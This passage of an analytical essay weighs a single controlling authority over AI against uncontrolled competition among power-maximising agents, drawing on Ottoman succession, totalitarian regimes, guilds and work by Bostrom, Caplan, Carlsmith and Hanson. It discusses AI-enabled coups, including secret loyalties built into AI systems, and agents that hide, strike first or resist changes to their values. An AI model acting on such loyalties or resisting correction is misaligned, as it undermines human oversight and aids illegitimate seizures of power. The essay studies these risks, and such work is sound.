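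Monarchs succeeded by a brother were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by a son. This seems to support the sultans' fear of their brothers, but part of the difference may arise because rebels who depose a king are unlikely to crown his son.

Civil wars show a similar pattern. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) examines what followed the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years. It uses natural deaths because unrest does not determine their timing. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and wars of succession declined drastically as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

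Living relatives can protect a ruler. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that monarchs in 27 European states were less likely to lose the throne to elites outside the family if they had more relatives, and that male relatives also made civil war less likely. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang, 2018) studied more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe and found fewer palace coups where rulers had a steady supply of male heirs. A sultan who killed his brothers may therefore have killed some of his best allies. But a brother is more likely to be an ally where the law gives him no claim to the throne, so the European result does not show that any particular sultan would have been safer if he had spared his brothers.

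The data weaken the claim that the Ottomans had to choose between fratricide and partition. Most European monarchies eventually kept their territory together through primogeniture, which let younger brothers live. But primogeniture sometimes put children or fools on the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell found that it at first made monarchs more likely to fall to foreign enemies, and that this disadvantage became an advantage only after two or three centuries. A dynasty surrounded by enemies could reasonably have thought it could not wait that long.

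### How far the comparison holds

Carlsmith's comparison with Cronus is most accurate when an authority judges agents by what they could do. The sultans killed infants because of their royal birth, and Stalin killed marshals because of their rank. A rule that restricted every AI system able to copy itself and evolve would also judge by capability, so it would restrict harmless systems too. By Ekinci's count, most of the executed princes had not tried to revolt. Because they were killed, nobody can know how many would have revolted later.

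The comparison also holds when the authority judges its own case. Ottoman sultans often asked a senior jurist to approve an execution, which should have been a safeguard. In 1621 Osman II wanted to kill his brother Mehmed before leaving on campaign. The empire's highest religious authority refused, so Osman asked another judge, who agreed in the hope of promotion. Rebellious soldiers killed Osman sixteen months later. Requiring an independent body's approval does little to restrain a ruler who can keep asking until someone agrees, or can reward the person who does.

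Threatened agents may also act first. Kokkonen and Sundell quote Montesquieu's remark that contenders for a throne have "a far greater incentive to ambition" when they expect prison or death if they fail. An agent has the same reason to hide or attack if it learns that an authority plans to eliminate its kind, even if it would otherwise have lived quietly. Clear rules about what agents may do would reduce this danger, provided that agents who obey are safe. A rule that punishes an agent for its nature cannot keep it safe, because the agent has no way to comply.

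Not creating an agent is different from killing one. Someone who is killed loses a future they usually wanted, but if a parent or an engineer decides against making a new mind, nobody exists to suffer that loss. Some philosophers think that failing to create a happy life is still a loss for the world, but few consider it comparable to murder. An agent that does not exist also cannot be frightened into striking first. A ban on creating power-maximisers therefore avoids much of the horror of the Cronus story, and looks more like what Zeus did to prevent the birth of a son.

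The difference between preventing births and killing narrows when someone has to enforce the ban. According to Alderson, the Ottomans kept imprisoned princes from having children, and for almost three hundred years no prince who stayed in the cage had any. The palace gave some princes slave women who had taken drugs to make them infertile. If one of the women gave birth anyway, the midwife was forbidden, on pain of death, to let the child live, according to the diplomat Mouradgea d'Ohsson, whom Alderson quotes. She left the umbilical cord untied so that nobody had to shed royal blood. Anyone who proposes a ban on creating certain minds needs to decide beforehand what will happen to any that are created illegally, since they will be no more to blame for their creation than those infants were.

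Taxing the growth of existing power-maximisers is much milder than killing or confining them, as some rulers did with potential rivals, and it lets the authority correct a mistake later.

The historical cases are least apt as analogies when the danger lies in an agent's values. Most of the princes would have governed the empire in much the same way, so they fought over who would rule, and a rule of inheritance could settle that. An eldest son had good reason to wait because he would eventually inherit everything, but a power-maximiser has no such reason. Defenders of control can fairly argue that European kings found an alternative to killing because their rivals had ordinary human ambitions.

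But that reply requires the authority to know that it is facing the unusual kind of rival, and an authority can be mistakenly sure of this, as Stalin was about his marshals.

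## Tyranny and stagnation under a single controller

People could not escape a tyrannical singleton by crossing a border, and it might never have a successor. Bostrom acknowledged this danger in his 2005 note on the idea, writing that any state can turn bad, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Stalin, by comparison, never ruled most of the world, and his successors eased his terror within a few years of his death.

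He listed several things that limit the damage when one state among many fails. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Neighbours may invade or intervene, and some of its people may leave. Inventions from other countries gradually reach it, and the example of better-run societies can inspire reform or revolution. All of these depend on people outside the failed state, so none would work against a bad singleton.

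Suppose each of a hundred states has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad in any decade, and that outside pressure corrects a bad state after 50 years on average. About five of the hundred will be bad at any one time. A singleton with the same 1 per cent chance and no outside correction will more likely than not turn bad within 700 years, and it will then stay bad. If nothing ever corrected the hundred states, about half of them would also be bad after 700 years, so dividing the world would not help by itself. A singleton therefore needs some internal substitute for outside pressure.

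Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions within itself. People could move from a badly run region to a better one, and regions could copy each other's successes. But this doesn't help with anything the centre decides for everyone. The Cato Institute objects to world government because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet". If a singleton banned a technology everywhere, nobody could move somewhere that allowed it, or find out how such a place had fared. A bad singleton could also abolish the variety whenever it liked.

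### How totalitarian regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long a worldwide tyranny might last. He used "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake how people behave, and therefore to control almost everything they do. The main examples did not last long, and Caplan wanted to know whether that was inevitable or lucky.

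Caplan concluded that the fall of Nazi Germany was mostly luck. The regime fell only because other countries defeated it in war. He thought Hitler would otherwise have ruled for life, since Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. That slightly understates the opposition, because German officers nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, but the regime survived until the Allies arrived.

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes softened under new leaders. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely returned Chinese farming to private hands. In 1985 the Soviet leadership, short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who began moderate reforms and lost control of them. Caplan argues that these systems changed because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives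 and wealth, not because the systems had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime survives if it can keep choosing leaders who believe in it. He thought this had been difficult mainly because other countries were visibly richer and happier, and high officials were the most likely to see those countries. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas from abroad. It falls behind, perhaps so far that other countries can remove it at little risk to themselves.

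A world government would not have this problem, because its officials would have no better society to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan added that stagnation might make such a government more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that requires officials to work out which changes threaten the regime.

North Korea is a difficult case for this argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, although South Korea is far richer. The regime also built nuclear weapons, which make it risky to remove despite the country's poverty. Having a more successful neighbor evidently does not always lead to reform. Tyranny therefore looks more durable in general, and losing outside examples would be a less decisive change than Caplan supposed.

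Caplan expected better surveillance to add little, because past regimes were already good at crushing open dissent. They were bad at spotting doubters within the ruling party, and he thought brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify them. Drugs that stopped ageing would remove the need to choose successors. Assadi makes the same point about ageing, but presents it as one way humanity might keep its values.

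### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never falls, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he put the risk at 3 per cent if parents were free to use it as they liked, and 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively.

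The figures don't fit together well. If a single world state carries a 25 per cent risk, an overall risk of 5 per cent implies that the chance of such a state is at most 20 per cent. Yet Caplan also wrote that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means 60 per cent, the overall risk is at least 15 per cent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than 5 per cent. Nobody has observed a world government, so all these numbers are judgements. Caplan wrote in a 2008 Econlib post that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

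More usefully, he claims that the risk depends overwhelmingly on whether the world unites. He warned that exaggerated fears of another catastrophe could become the reason for creating a world government, which might turn out to be the greater threat. Advocates of controlling competing value systems offer this kind of reason.

In correspondence that Caplan reports in a footnote, Bostrom replied that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. He thought it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too fast. Several researchers now take that possibility much more seriously.

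### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Gorbachev. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers and plotters have always needed many people to obey them. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay for an OpenAI team that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, Dean Ball argues that this may soon change. Machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and governments could raise revenue from data centres instead of people's wages.

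*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that replacing people with machines could do harm without anyone plotting it. It claims that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation. Once machines outperform people at nearly everything, it argues, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and those that keep humans involved will lose out to those that don't.

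*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, concentrates on deliberate seizures of power and names three developments that would make them easier. Leaders of a government or company might use AI systems loyal only to them in place of staff who could refuse an illegal order. Someone might build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people use, and those systems might pass it on when they help design their successors. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable AI, which could give them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers.

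These developments could lead to a coup in several ways. The simplest is a military coup that uses robots and drones. The plotters would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. A group with a large lead in AI and robotics could also build its own arsenal until it could overpower the state. Or an elected leader could remove the checks on the office one by one, using AI systems to replace officials who would have resigned or leaked documents.

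The proposed safeguards are meant to ensure that seizing power still requires many people's consent. AI developers would train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, check them for secret loyalties, protect them from tampering, and share access to powerful capabilities among several institutions. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any single person from directing enough of it to seize power. The report also advises governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless they have to.

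Top-down control conflicts with the report's advice against letting anyone hold concentrated capability, because an authority would need that sort of capability to stop any dangerous competitor, anywhere. The conflict is worst while the authority is being set up, since whoever controls the project then might keep control of it.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company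 becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figures suggest that the people best placed to build a singleton are also the most likely to misuse it, although they mix intuition with a simple model that itself depends on intuitive estimates.

### Why rulers may still need people

The essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* argues that AI is unlikely to free rulers from relying on others. Dictators usually have to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones. AI seems to spare them that choice because it can watch subordinates more closely or replace them. In 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of its federal operations within two years.

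But somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the machines. A ruler who cannot judge this work depends on a few engineers, who could delay a system's warning or change what it classifies as a threat. The essay compares them to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which at first protected emperors but later auctioned the empire. Governments that rent AI from abroad depend on foreigners instead. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month.

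Officials may also resist systems that monitor them. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments found this intolerable and began to roll the system back in 2019.

These obstacles make a dictator less secure but do much less to protect the public. Engineers who can cut off a ruler's information may install another ruler or take power themselves, which is the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe. A world government would have no foreign suppliers to put pressure on it. The obstacles would also shrink if AI systems learned to maintain themselves, as one prominent researcher told the essay's writer they soon would.

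AI may also help people resist. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also gives activists new ways to organize and makes corruption harder to hide. Under a singleton, how much AI helped people resist would depend on which tools the authority let them have. A ban on powerful AI outside government would leave only the authority with the advantages of AI.

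### Guilds, monopolies and rot

Even a well-meaning authority might do great harm by preventing anything new. Carlsmith compared a controlled world to one run by guilds and monopolies, which can stay incompetent for a long time because they keep everyone else out. He feared that exploration and experiment would end, and that a single world culture would be badly adapted without anyone being able to tell.

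Hanson worries that institutions rot with age, which is a more general reason to expect decay. On his blog he compared them to large software systems. Programmers keep adapting an old program to new needs, and each change makes the next one harder, until writing a new program takes less effort. He thinks something similar happens to firms, legal codes and empires. People usually replace the old system with a new one, often because a competitor has already built it, but a world government would have no competitors.

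*The Mortality of Companies* (2015), by Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton and colleagues, does not show the ageing that this argument predicts. It covered more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group of companies disappeared within a decade or so, but old companies were no more likely to disappear than young ones. However, the study counted mergers as deaths. The old companies had also survived competition, which a world government would not have done, so they may have been unusually sound.

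The best evidence on Carlsmith's comparison comes from the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie. In *The European Guilds* (2019), she collected thousands of records of what craft and merchant guilds did over several centuries. She found that guilds mostly kept prices high and newcomers out, including most women, Jews and migrants, and that they often opposed inventions that threatened their members' incomes. For example, guild weavers in many cities fought the ribbon loom, which let one worker weave many ribbons at a time, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany.

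A merchant had already smuggled one of these looms from the Netherlands to the Swiss city of Basel, which became a leading centre of ribbon-making. A singleton would prevent this kind of escape. Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente (2020) argue that such escapes were decisive for industrialization. In their model, a guild blocks labour-saving machines when it faces no outside competition, but when nearby towns can undercut it, blocking the machines only loses it customers. They conclude that England industrialized long before China because its towns competed more closely, not because its market was larger.

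Other historians defend guilds. Stephan Epstein argued in 1998 that they made it worthwhile for masters to train apprentices, and that travelling journeymen spread new techniques between towns. Ogilvie replies that apprenticeship also flourished where guilds were weak or absent. She notes that guilds were relatively weak in the Netherlands and England, the most successful economies of the period. This comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differed from the rest of Europe in many other ways.

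A government can tax growth across the whole economy, while a guild gains little from it. A world government might therefore welcome inventions that a guild would oppose.

### Rulers who feared railways

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) why rulers sometimes block new technology that would make their country richer. The technology can enrich people outside the ruling group and weaken the advantages that keep that group in power. Rulers would have no reason to block it if they could hold those people to a promise to share their gains and never take power, but nobody can enforce such a promise.

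In an invented example, a ruler collects 100 a year from the economy, and a new technology would raise that to 120 but cut the ruler's chance of keeping power from 95 per cent to 75. The ruler's expected revenue is 95 if the technology is blocked and 90 if it is allowed, so the ruler blocks it. A ruler with so many competitors that the chance of keeping power is 50 per cent either way does better by allowing it, with 60 instead of 50. So does a ruler whom nobody can remove, with 120 instead of 100. The danger of blocking therefore comes from rulers who are fairly safe but could lose power.

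Foreign threats reduce the danger that a ruler will block new technology. If backwardness also brought a 30 per cent chance of conquest, blocking would be worth only about 67 to the nervous ruler, who would then allow the technology.

Acemoglu and Robinson contrast Britain and Germany, where the old elites accepted industry, with Russia and Austria-Hungary, where they resisted it. Francis I of Austria is supposed to have turned down a railway "lest the revolution might come into the country". In Russia the finance minister, Egor Kankrin, opposed railways, and before 1842 the country had only one, a short line from St Petersburg to nearby royal residences. Russia changed course after Britain and France defeated it in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856. The government freed the serfs in 1861 and encouraged railway building.

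The railway cases are less clear than this summary suggests. Francis died in 1835, and Austria's first steam railway was running by the end of 1837. Nicholas I of Russia overruled Kankrin in 1842 and ordered a line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which opened in 1851, before the Crimean War. Both countries were also poorer than Britain, and Russia's distances were enormous, so railways were a riskier investment there. Fear of revolution may have delayed railways in both countries, but only by some years.

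The model is still useful as a warning about a singleton. Without foreign enemies, a singleton would face no penalty for blocking an invention. If it were perfectly secure, it would have no selfish reason to block one. But it would probably be least secure in its early years, when its founders were also deciding which technologies to ban. And since preventing dangerous competitors would be part of its job, it could describe almost any ban that kept it in power as protecting everyone.

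Tyranny and stagnation would reinforce each other. A ruler who fears rivals blocks the inventions that might create them, and a society without new sources of wealth or knowledge produces fewer people able to challenge the ruler. Fear also keeps a tyrant badly informed. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states avoid reporting looming disasters because doing so can sound disloyal, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of the coming German invasion. An incompetent regime can still survive, since it may be good at tasks that mainly need force and resources. The Soviet Union was poor and badly governed, but Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by giving them top priority. A singleton might likewise stay very good at suppressing competitors after it had become bad at everything else.

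### One empire or many states

The historian Walter Scheidel argues that a lack of rivals leads to stagnation. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), he estimates that the Roman Empire once ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, and that no later state ruled more than about a fifth. China, by contrast, reunited repeatedly. Scheidel believes that Europe's failure to rebuild an empire made modern growth possible, because competing states needed money and new ideas, and no single ruler could stop an experiment everywhere.

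For example, Chinese fleets sailed as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, but the voyages ended when the court lost interest. When the king of Portugal refused to pay for Christopher Columbus's voyage, Columbus took the idea to Spain. Thinkers could also move between countries. John Locke fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683, when the English government suspected him of plotting against the king, and published his main works after he returned in 1689.

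Fragmentation alone was not enough to bring about industrialization. The western Roman Empire ended in 476, some 1,300 years before the Industrial Revolution. India was also divided for much of its history and did not industrialize first. China was exceptionally inventive under the Song dynasty, which ruled most of its people, although powerful neighbours threatened it. Europe's rivalries also caused wars, including the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which killed millions. Scheidel accepts that other conditions were necessary. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), stresses one of them, a community of scholars who wrote to each other across borders, so that ideas could spread across a continent where no government could suppress them.

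Mokyr's account offers some hope for Bostrom's plan to keep a variety of societies within a singleton. Regions could have different laws while their people shared knowledge and moved freely, and the singleton would prevent wars between them. China tried something similar in 1980, when its government opened Shenzhen and three other special economic zones where foreign firms could invest under looser rules. The zones grew quickly, and the government extended many of their policies to the rest of the country.

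But China had outside models for the zones. Shenzhen lies next to Hong Kong, which was already rich, and Deng had seen Singapore's success on a visit in 1978. A singleton would have to generate its own examples by permitting experiments that its leaders did not yet believe in. It could not permit every experiment, because some might produce the agents it exists to stop. For example, letting the inhabitants of one region copy themselves without limit would be very informative, but it might also make further experiments impossible.

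### Whether anyone could hold it to its limits

The usual protection against bad rulers is a constitution, and a singleton could have one. The phrase "parchment barriers" in Ball's essay comes from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that written limits could restrain those in power. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that they sometimes do, because people can use a constitution to recognize when a ruler has gone too far and all resist at the same time. A ruler who expects this keeps to the limits. The constitution needs no outside enforcer, but it works only if people who resist together could win.

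By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy. If the public could overthrow it, a coalition of power-maximisers perhaps could too. Weingast's mechanism relies on the public being able to overthrow a ruler, so it fails for any singleton strong enough to hold off such a coalition, unless the force that would resist the singleton is part of it.

Bostrom's minimal singleton, a machine that enforces a few rules and leaves everything else alone, does not avoid the difficulty, because it would need enough power to stop every competitor even if it used little of it. Only its design would restrain it, and nobody could correct a flawed design unless someone kept the ability to change it. Whoever had that ability would be the real ruler.

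It is more promising to divide the power so that no part can act alone but the whole can still defeat any competitor. Suppose five separate bodies each control a share of the singleton's forces, and it can act only if at least three agree. If each body has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in any century, independently of the others, the chance that three or more do so in the same century is about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five to agree would reduce the chance of tyranny to one in 100,000. But a single corrupt body could then stop the singleton from acting against a dangerous competitor, and there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one would be corrupt.

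Poland suffered from a rule of this kind. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, any one member of its parliament could veto all the laws passed in a session. The rule protected the nobles from royal tyranny, but foreign governments learned to bribe members to use it. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, too late to save the country. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of it among themselves.

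The three-out-of-five rule is a sensible compromise, but it would not last as long as advocates of control need it to. Even if every corrupt body were replaced at the end of each century, the bodies would more likely than not fail together within about 8,000 years. Independence is also hard to maintain. If all five bodies relied on the same AI model, the chance of failure would be the chance that this model had a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty. Davidson and his colleagues recommend several suppliers of military AI for much the same reason.

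Some checks might also have no real force. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez of six AI systems, from democracies as well as autocracies, for surveillance, predictive policing and manipulating information. One of the warning signs the researchers looked for was the "symbolic safeguard", an oversight process that cannot enforce anything. A court that had to approve a million AI decisions a day would probably become one. In an interview that Qureshi summarized, Hadshar argues that existing checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that people with vast AI workforces might get around them.

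The overseers could have their own AI systems, as fast as those they oversee. Each body would need enough capability to understand what the others were doing and enough force to refuse to go along with it. This could constrain a singleton for a time. The protection would come from rivalry among its parts, so the singleton would have to preserve some internal competition for power and stop the most power-hungry part from winning.

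## Is uncontrolled competition worse than control?

Dividing a singleton's power might restrain it for a time, but nobody could guarantee that it would never become a tyranny or end progress. Whether to take that risk depends on how bad uncontrolled competition would be. Someone who expects power-maximisers to win an open competition could still prefer to let them win, if their world would be tolerable and a failed attempt at control would lead to a worse one.

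### What the winners' world would contain

In his July talk, Carlsmith asked what the world would be like if selection constantly favoured power-maximisers. Many futurists expect it to be worthless. They reason that power and goodness are different things, so if everyone pursues power as hard as possible, the results will stop being good, even if the two were closely linked at first. Carlsmith compared consciousness to holidays at a very demanding firm, which gives its staff only as much time off as they need to keep working. If unconscious workers do the job better, consciousness disappears.

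A world full of suffering would be worse than an empty one. Assadi notes that competition might give digital minds more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. Either could make them more productive, so the pressure to work hard is not enough to predict which they would feel.

Assadi also points out that competition largely produced today's world, which contains many good things. Fitness and goodness may be related, then, but he sees no reason to assume they are perfectly correlated. Suppose there are a million possible kinds of agent, whose competitiveness and goodness each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The most competitive kind would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in competitiveness, but its expected goodness would be only about 2.4 standard deviations above average. That is good, but far short of the best kind. Assadi thinks even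 a good future could count as a catastrophe if it fell drastically short of what was possible. Those who expect a worthless world would reply that the correlation disappears under extreme competition.

Carlsmith thought a world of uncontrolled competition might be less bleak than it sounds. Power-maximisers would need to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight clever rivals, so they would probably be extremely intelligent. An audience member objected that a superintelligence might release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that this could happen, since viruses kill people without being clever, but he thought intense competition would eventually require intelligence.

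Consciousness might come with intelligence. Nobody knows what consciousness requires, but perhaps any mind that can model the world and itself and reflect on its own states is conscious to some degree. If so, a world of power-maximisers would contain a great deal of consciousness. This possibility is less reassuring in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, where minds break up into specialized modules, because perhaps no module would model itself.

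Other good things seem less secure. Pleasure might come from getting what one wants, though Carlsmith was more doubtful about that. Some people think beauty follows from good function, as in a gazelle, but he did not find missiles very beautiful, though they function well too. Agents often gain by cooperating with those who can offer something in return, which leaves out the weak. The future might at least have variety, because rivals that keep adapting to each other can form something like an ecosystem. It would still have wars, and he suggested that people might feel about it as they feel about nature now, with some seeing good and bad in it and others horrified.

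Another audience member expected competition between AI systems to work like a market, where firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. If an unconscious machine that wants paperclips trades with an unconscious machine that wants staples, both get more of what they want, and nobody enjoys it.

### Thinkers who trust competition

The English philosopher Nick Land expects an AI devoted to becoming more intelligent to outcompete any AI with another purpose, until intelligence is the only goal left. He welcomes this outcome, which others fear. He has written that "everything of value has been built in Hell", because only the endless culling of the less fit has produced anything complex. According to Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*, he loathed the language of human rights and human values and tried to debunk the Enlightenment idea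 behind it, that everyone is part of one humanity.

This forecast is doubtful. An AI that wants paperclips also has a reason to become more intelligent, since that would help it make more of them, so it need not fall behind. Thinking also takes time and energy, and competition often favours organisms that do none, such as bacteria. Even if Land is right about who would win, that does not mean anyone should want them to. His more serious claim is that whatever escapes selection decays, which is close to Hanson's worry about rot.

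Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, trusted evolution because he thought it was heading towards God. He believed that complexity, consciousness and love were growing together and would culminate in what he called the Omega Point. Carlsmith described this view as "like Nick Land, except it's good", and was amused that Teilhard dismissed the danger of an asteroid because history was clearly going somewhere. Without Teilhard's faith, past progress is weak evidence that evolution leads somewhere good. Bostrom argued that observers would see a record of progress even if evolution had failed on most planets.

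Hanson gives more weight to competition's record. His *Earth a status report* responds to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander blames competition for a long list of social failures and hopes that a friendly superintelligent AI will end that competition. Hanson credits competition with everything that has gone right. It has governed life for four billion years and animals with brains for at least half a billion. He thinks the lives of those animals, and of the hundred billion or so humans so far, have on average been worth living.

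The claim about animals is hard to establish. A large female cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, but if the population is stable, only about two of her offspring survive to breed. Most animals with brains may have died very young, and nobody knows whether such lives are worth living. The claim about humans is stronger, because many people who lived in harsh conditions have said they were glad to be alive. But future competitors might differ from humans much more than humans differ from each other.

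Hanson also accepts that his descendants' values will change. For example, if they came to communicate mostly by text, they might lose interest in sound and therefore in music, which he does not find terrible. He asks people who want to preserve human values which ones they mean. Hardly anyone wants to fix musical tastes forever or would be satisfied if only the desire to reproduce survived. Alexander seems to want something in between, but Hanson complains that Alexander never specifies what.

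Hanson predicts that further competition will lead his descendants to value reproduction directly and abstractly, which would make them very close to power-maximisers. He therefore disagrees with advocates of control partly about how bad that world would be, and better forecasts of who will win could not settle that disagreement.

### When competition produces kindness

Recent debate has focused on when competition would produce values that humans recognize. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge uses plankton to argue that fierce competition need not make everything alike. Plankton compete in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, so species with different strengths can coexist.

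Millidge traces human kindness to competition too. A group whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who fight alone, and affection, anger at cheats and moral rules help hold groups together. He expects such values to evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, can communicate, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. The agents must also be unable to calculate in each case whether cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as a ban on stealing.

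The prisoner's dilemma shows why equal power and repeated meetings matter. Two agents get 3 points each in a round when both cooperate, and 1 each when both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Suppose a victim never cooperates with the cheat again. Cheating then gains 2 points in the current round and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating does at least as well if each round has at least a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. But if the victim is too weak to stop cooperating, the cheat can collect 5 points in every round. Selfish agents can therefore have good reason to cooperate with their equals and exploit weaker agents. A commenter on Millidge's talk made a similar point about how humans have treated other animals.

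AI systems might cooperate better than humans because they could share memories and inspect each other's thoughts. Millidge admits that this could also make human values unnecessary. Agents would not need trust if they could read each other's minds, or moral rules if they could calculate exactly when to cheat. AIs that each cared about only one thing would also have less to trade than people, who want many things.

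Other commenters questioned whether cooperation amounts to goodness. One distinguished real friendship from friendly behaviour that is merely useful, which an agent can easily drop. Another said that companies have reputations and make agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Millidge mostly agreed. He replied that competition had produced goodness in human evolution but does not always do so, and that future cooperation need not include humans. A world of power-maximisers might therefore have alliances, laws and manners without anyone having a life worth living.

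### The objection to choosing what others will value

Some people would object to control even if competition would end badly, because they think nobody has the right to decide what everyone else will value. Carlsmith examined this objection in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

Hanson accused people who fear AI of intolerance towards minds unlike their own, and argued that human values will change greatly even without AI. After all, people today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not force their values on later generations. In the essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that this gladness proves little, because almost any agent is glad to have its own values. Beings that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped their creation. He would rather ask whether the Greeks would approve of modern values after full reflection.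 Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have changed his mind if someone had explained why it was wrong. But Hanson doubts that reason drives such changes. If future values would horrify people today even after careful thought, people who care about the future have a reason to influence those values.

C. S. Lewis made a more radical objection in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation that could give its descendants any values it liked. Unless an objective moral law bound both the designers and their descendants, he thought, the designers would be tyrants and everyone after them would be slaves. Carlsmith disagrees in the essay *On the abolition of man*. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy. Creating Bob does not enslave him, Carlsmith argues, since Bob still acts on his own reasons and would be glad to exist.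 Changing Alice's mind against her will after she exists would be very different.

This argument defends a ban on creating power-maximisers better than it defends altering them later. Carlsmith acknowledges that it has other limits. A dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would still seem like a tyrant. Developers also adjust an AI system's workings repeatedly rather than creating it with finished values in one step, and at some point the system may have values that it does not want them to change.

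If we left the future's values alone, other people would still influence them, and so would nature, which produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer either influence to deliberate choice, although he thinks it is often wise not to intervene.

The essay *Being nicer than Clippy* presents the pluralist objection most clearly. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to turn their own property into paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. In his scenario, they also work harder and coordinate better than everyone else, and after some decades they lawfully become the most powerful group. Everyone else keeps secure rights and ample property, but most of the resources in the universe become paperclips.

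Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race for unclaimed land, which does not justify force the way an invasion does. He warns that using violence against more and more kinds of difference leads to either constant violence or a world where everyone has the same values. His argument is a serious problem for top-down control, because a competitive value system might win such a race without robbing or threatening anyone.

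The objection is weaker when the other side will not respect the same limits. Carlsmith writes that liberal tolerance "has never been a blank check", and that a liberal society needs force to defend itself against people who would murder or enslave others. In the story, everyone somehow knows that the paperclip lovers will keep obeying the law once they are strong enough to break it. A real government could not know this about power-maximisers, because they would have good reason to behave well while they were weak. It could impose safeguards on every group in advance, such as limits on private armies. These would not punish anyone for their values, but they would not stop the peaceful takeover in the story either.

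Taxes fall between tolerance and force. Carlsmith asks whether a society could tax rich paperclip lovers to help many poor people who prefer staples, and he leaves the question open. Most liberal societies already tax the rich for purposes that some rich people dislike. A general tax on very large fortunes would therefore be easier to defend than a tax aimed at people with the wrong values.

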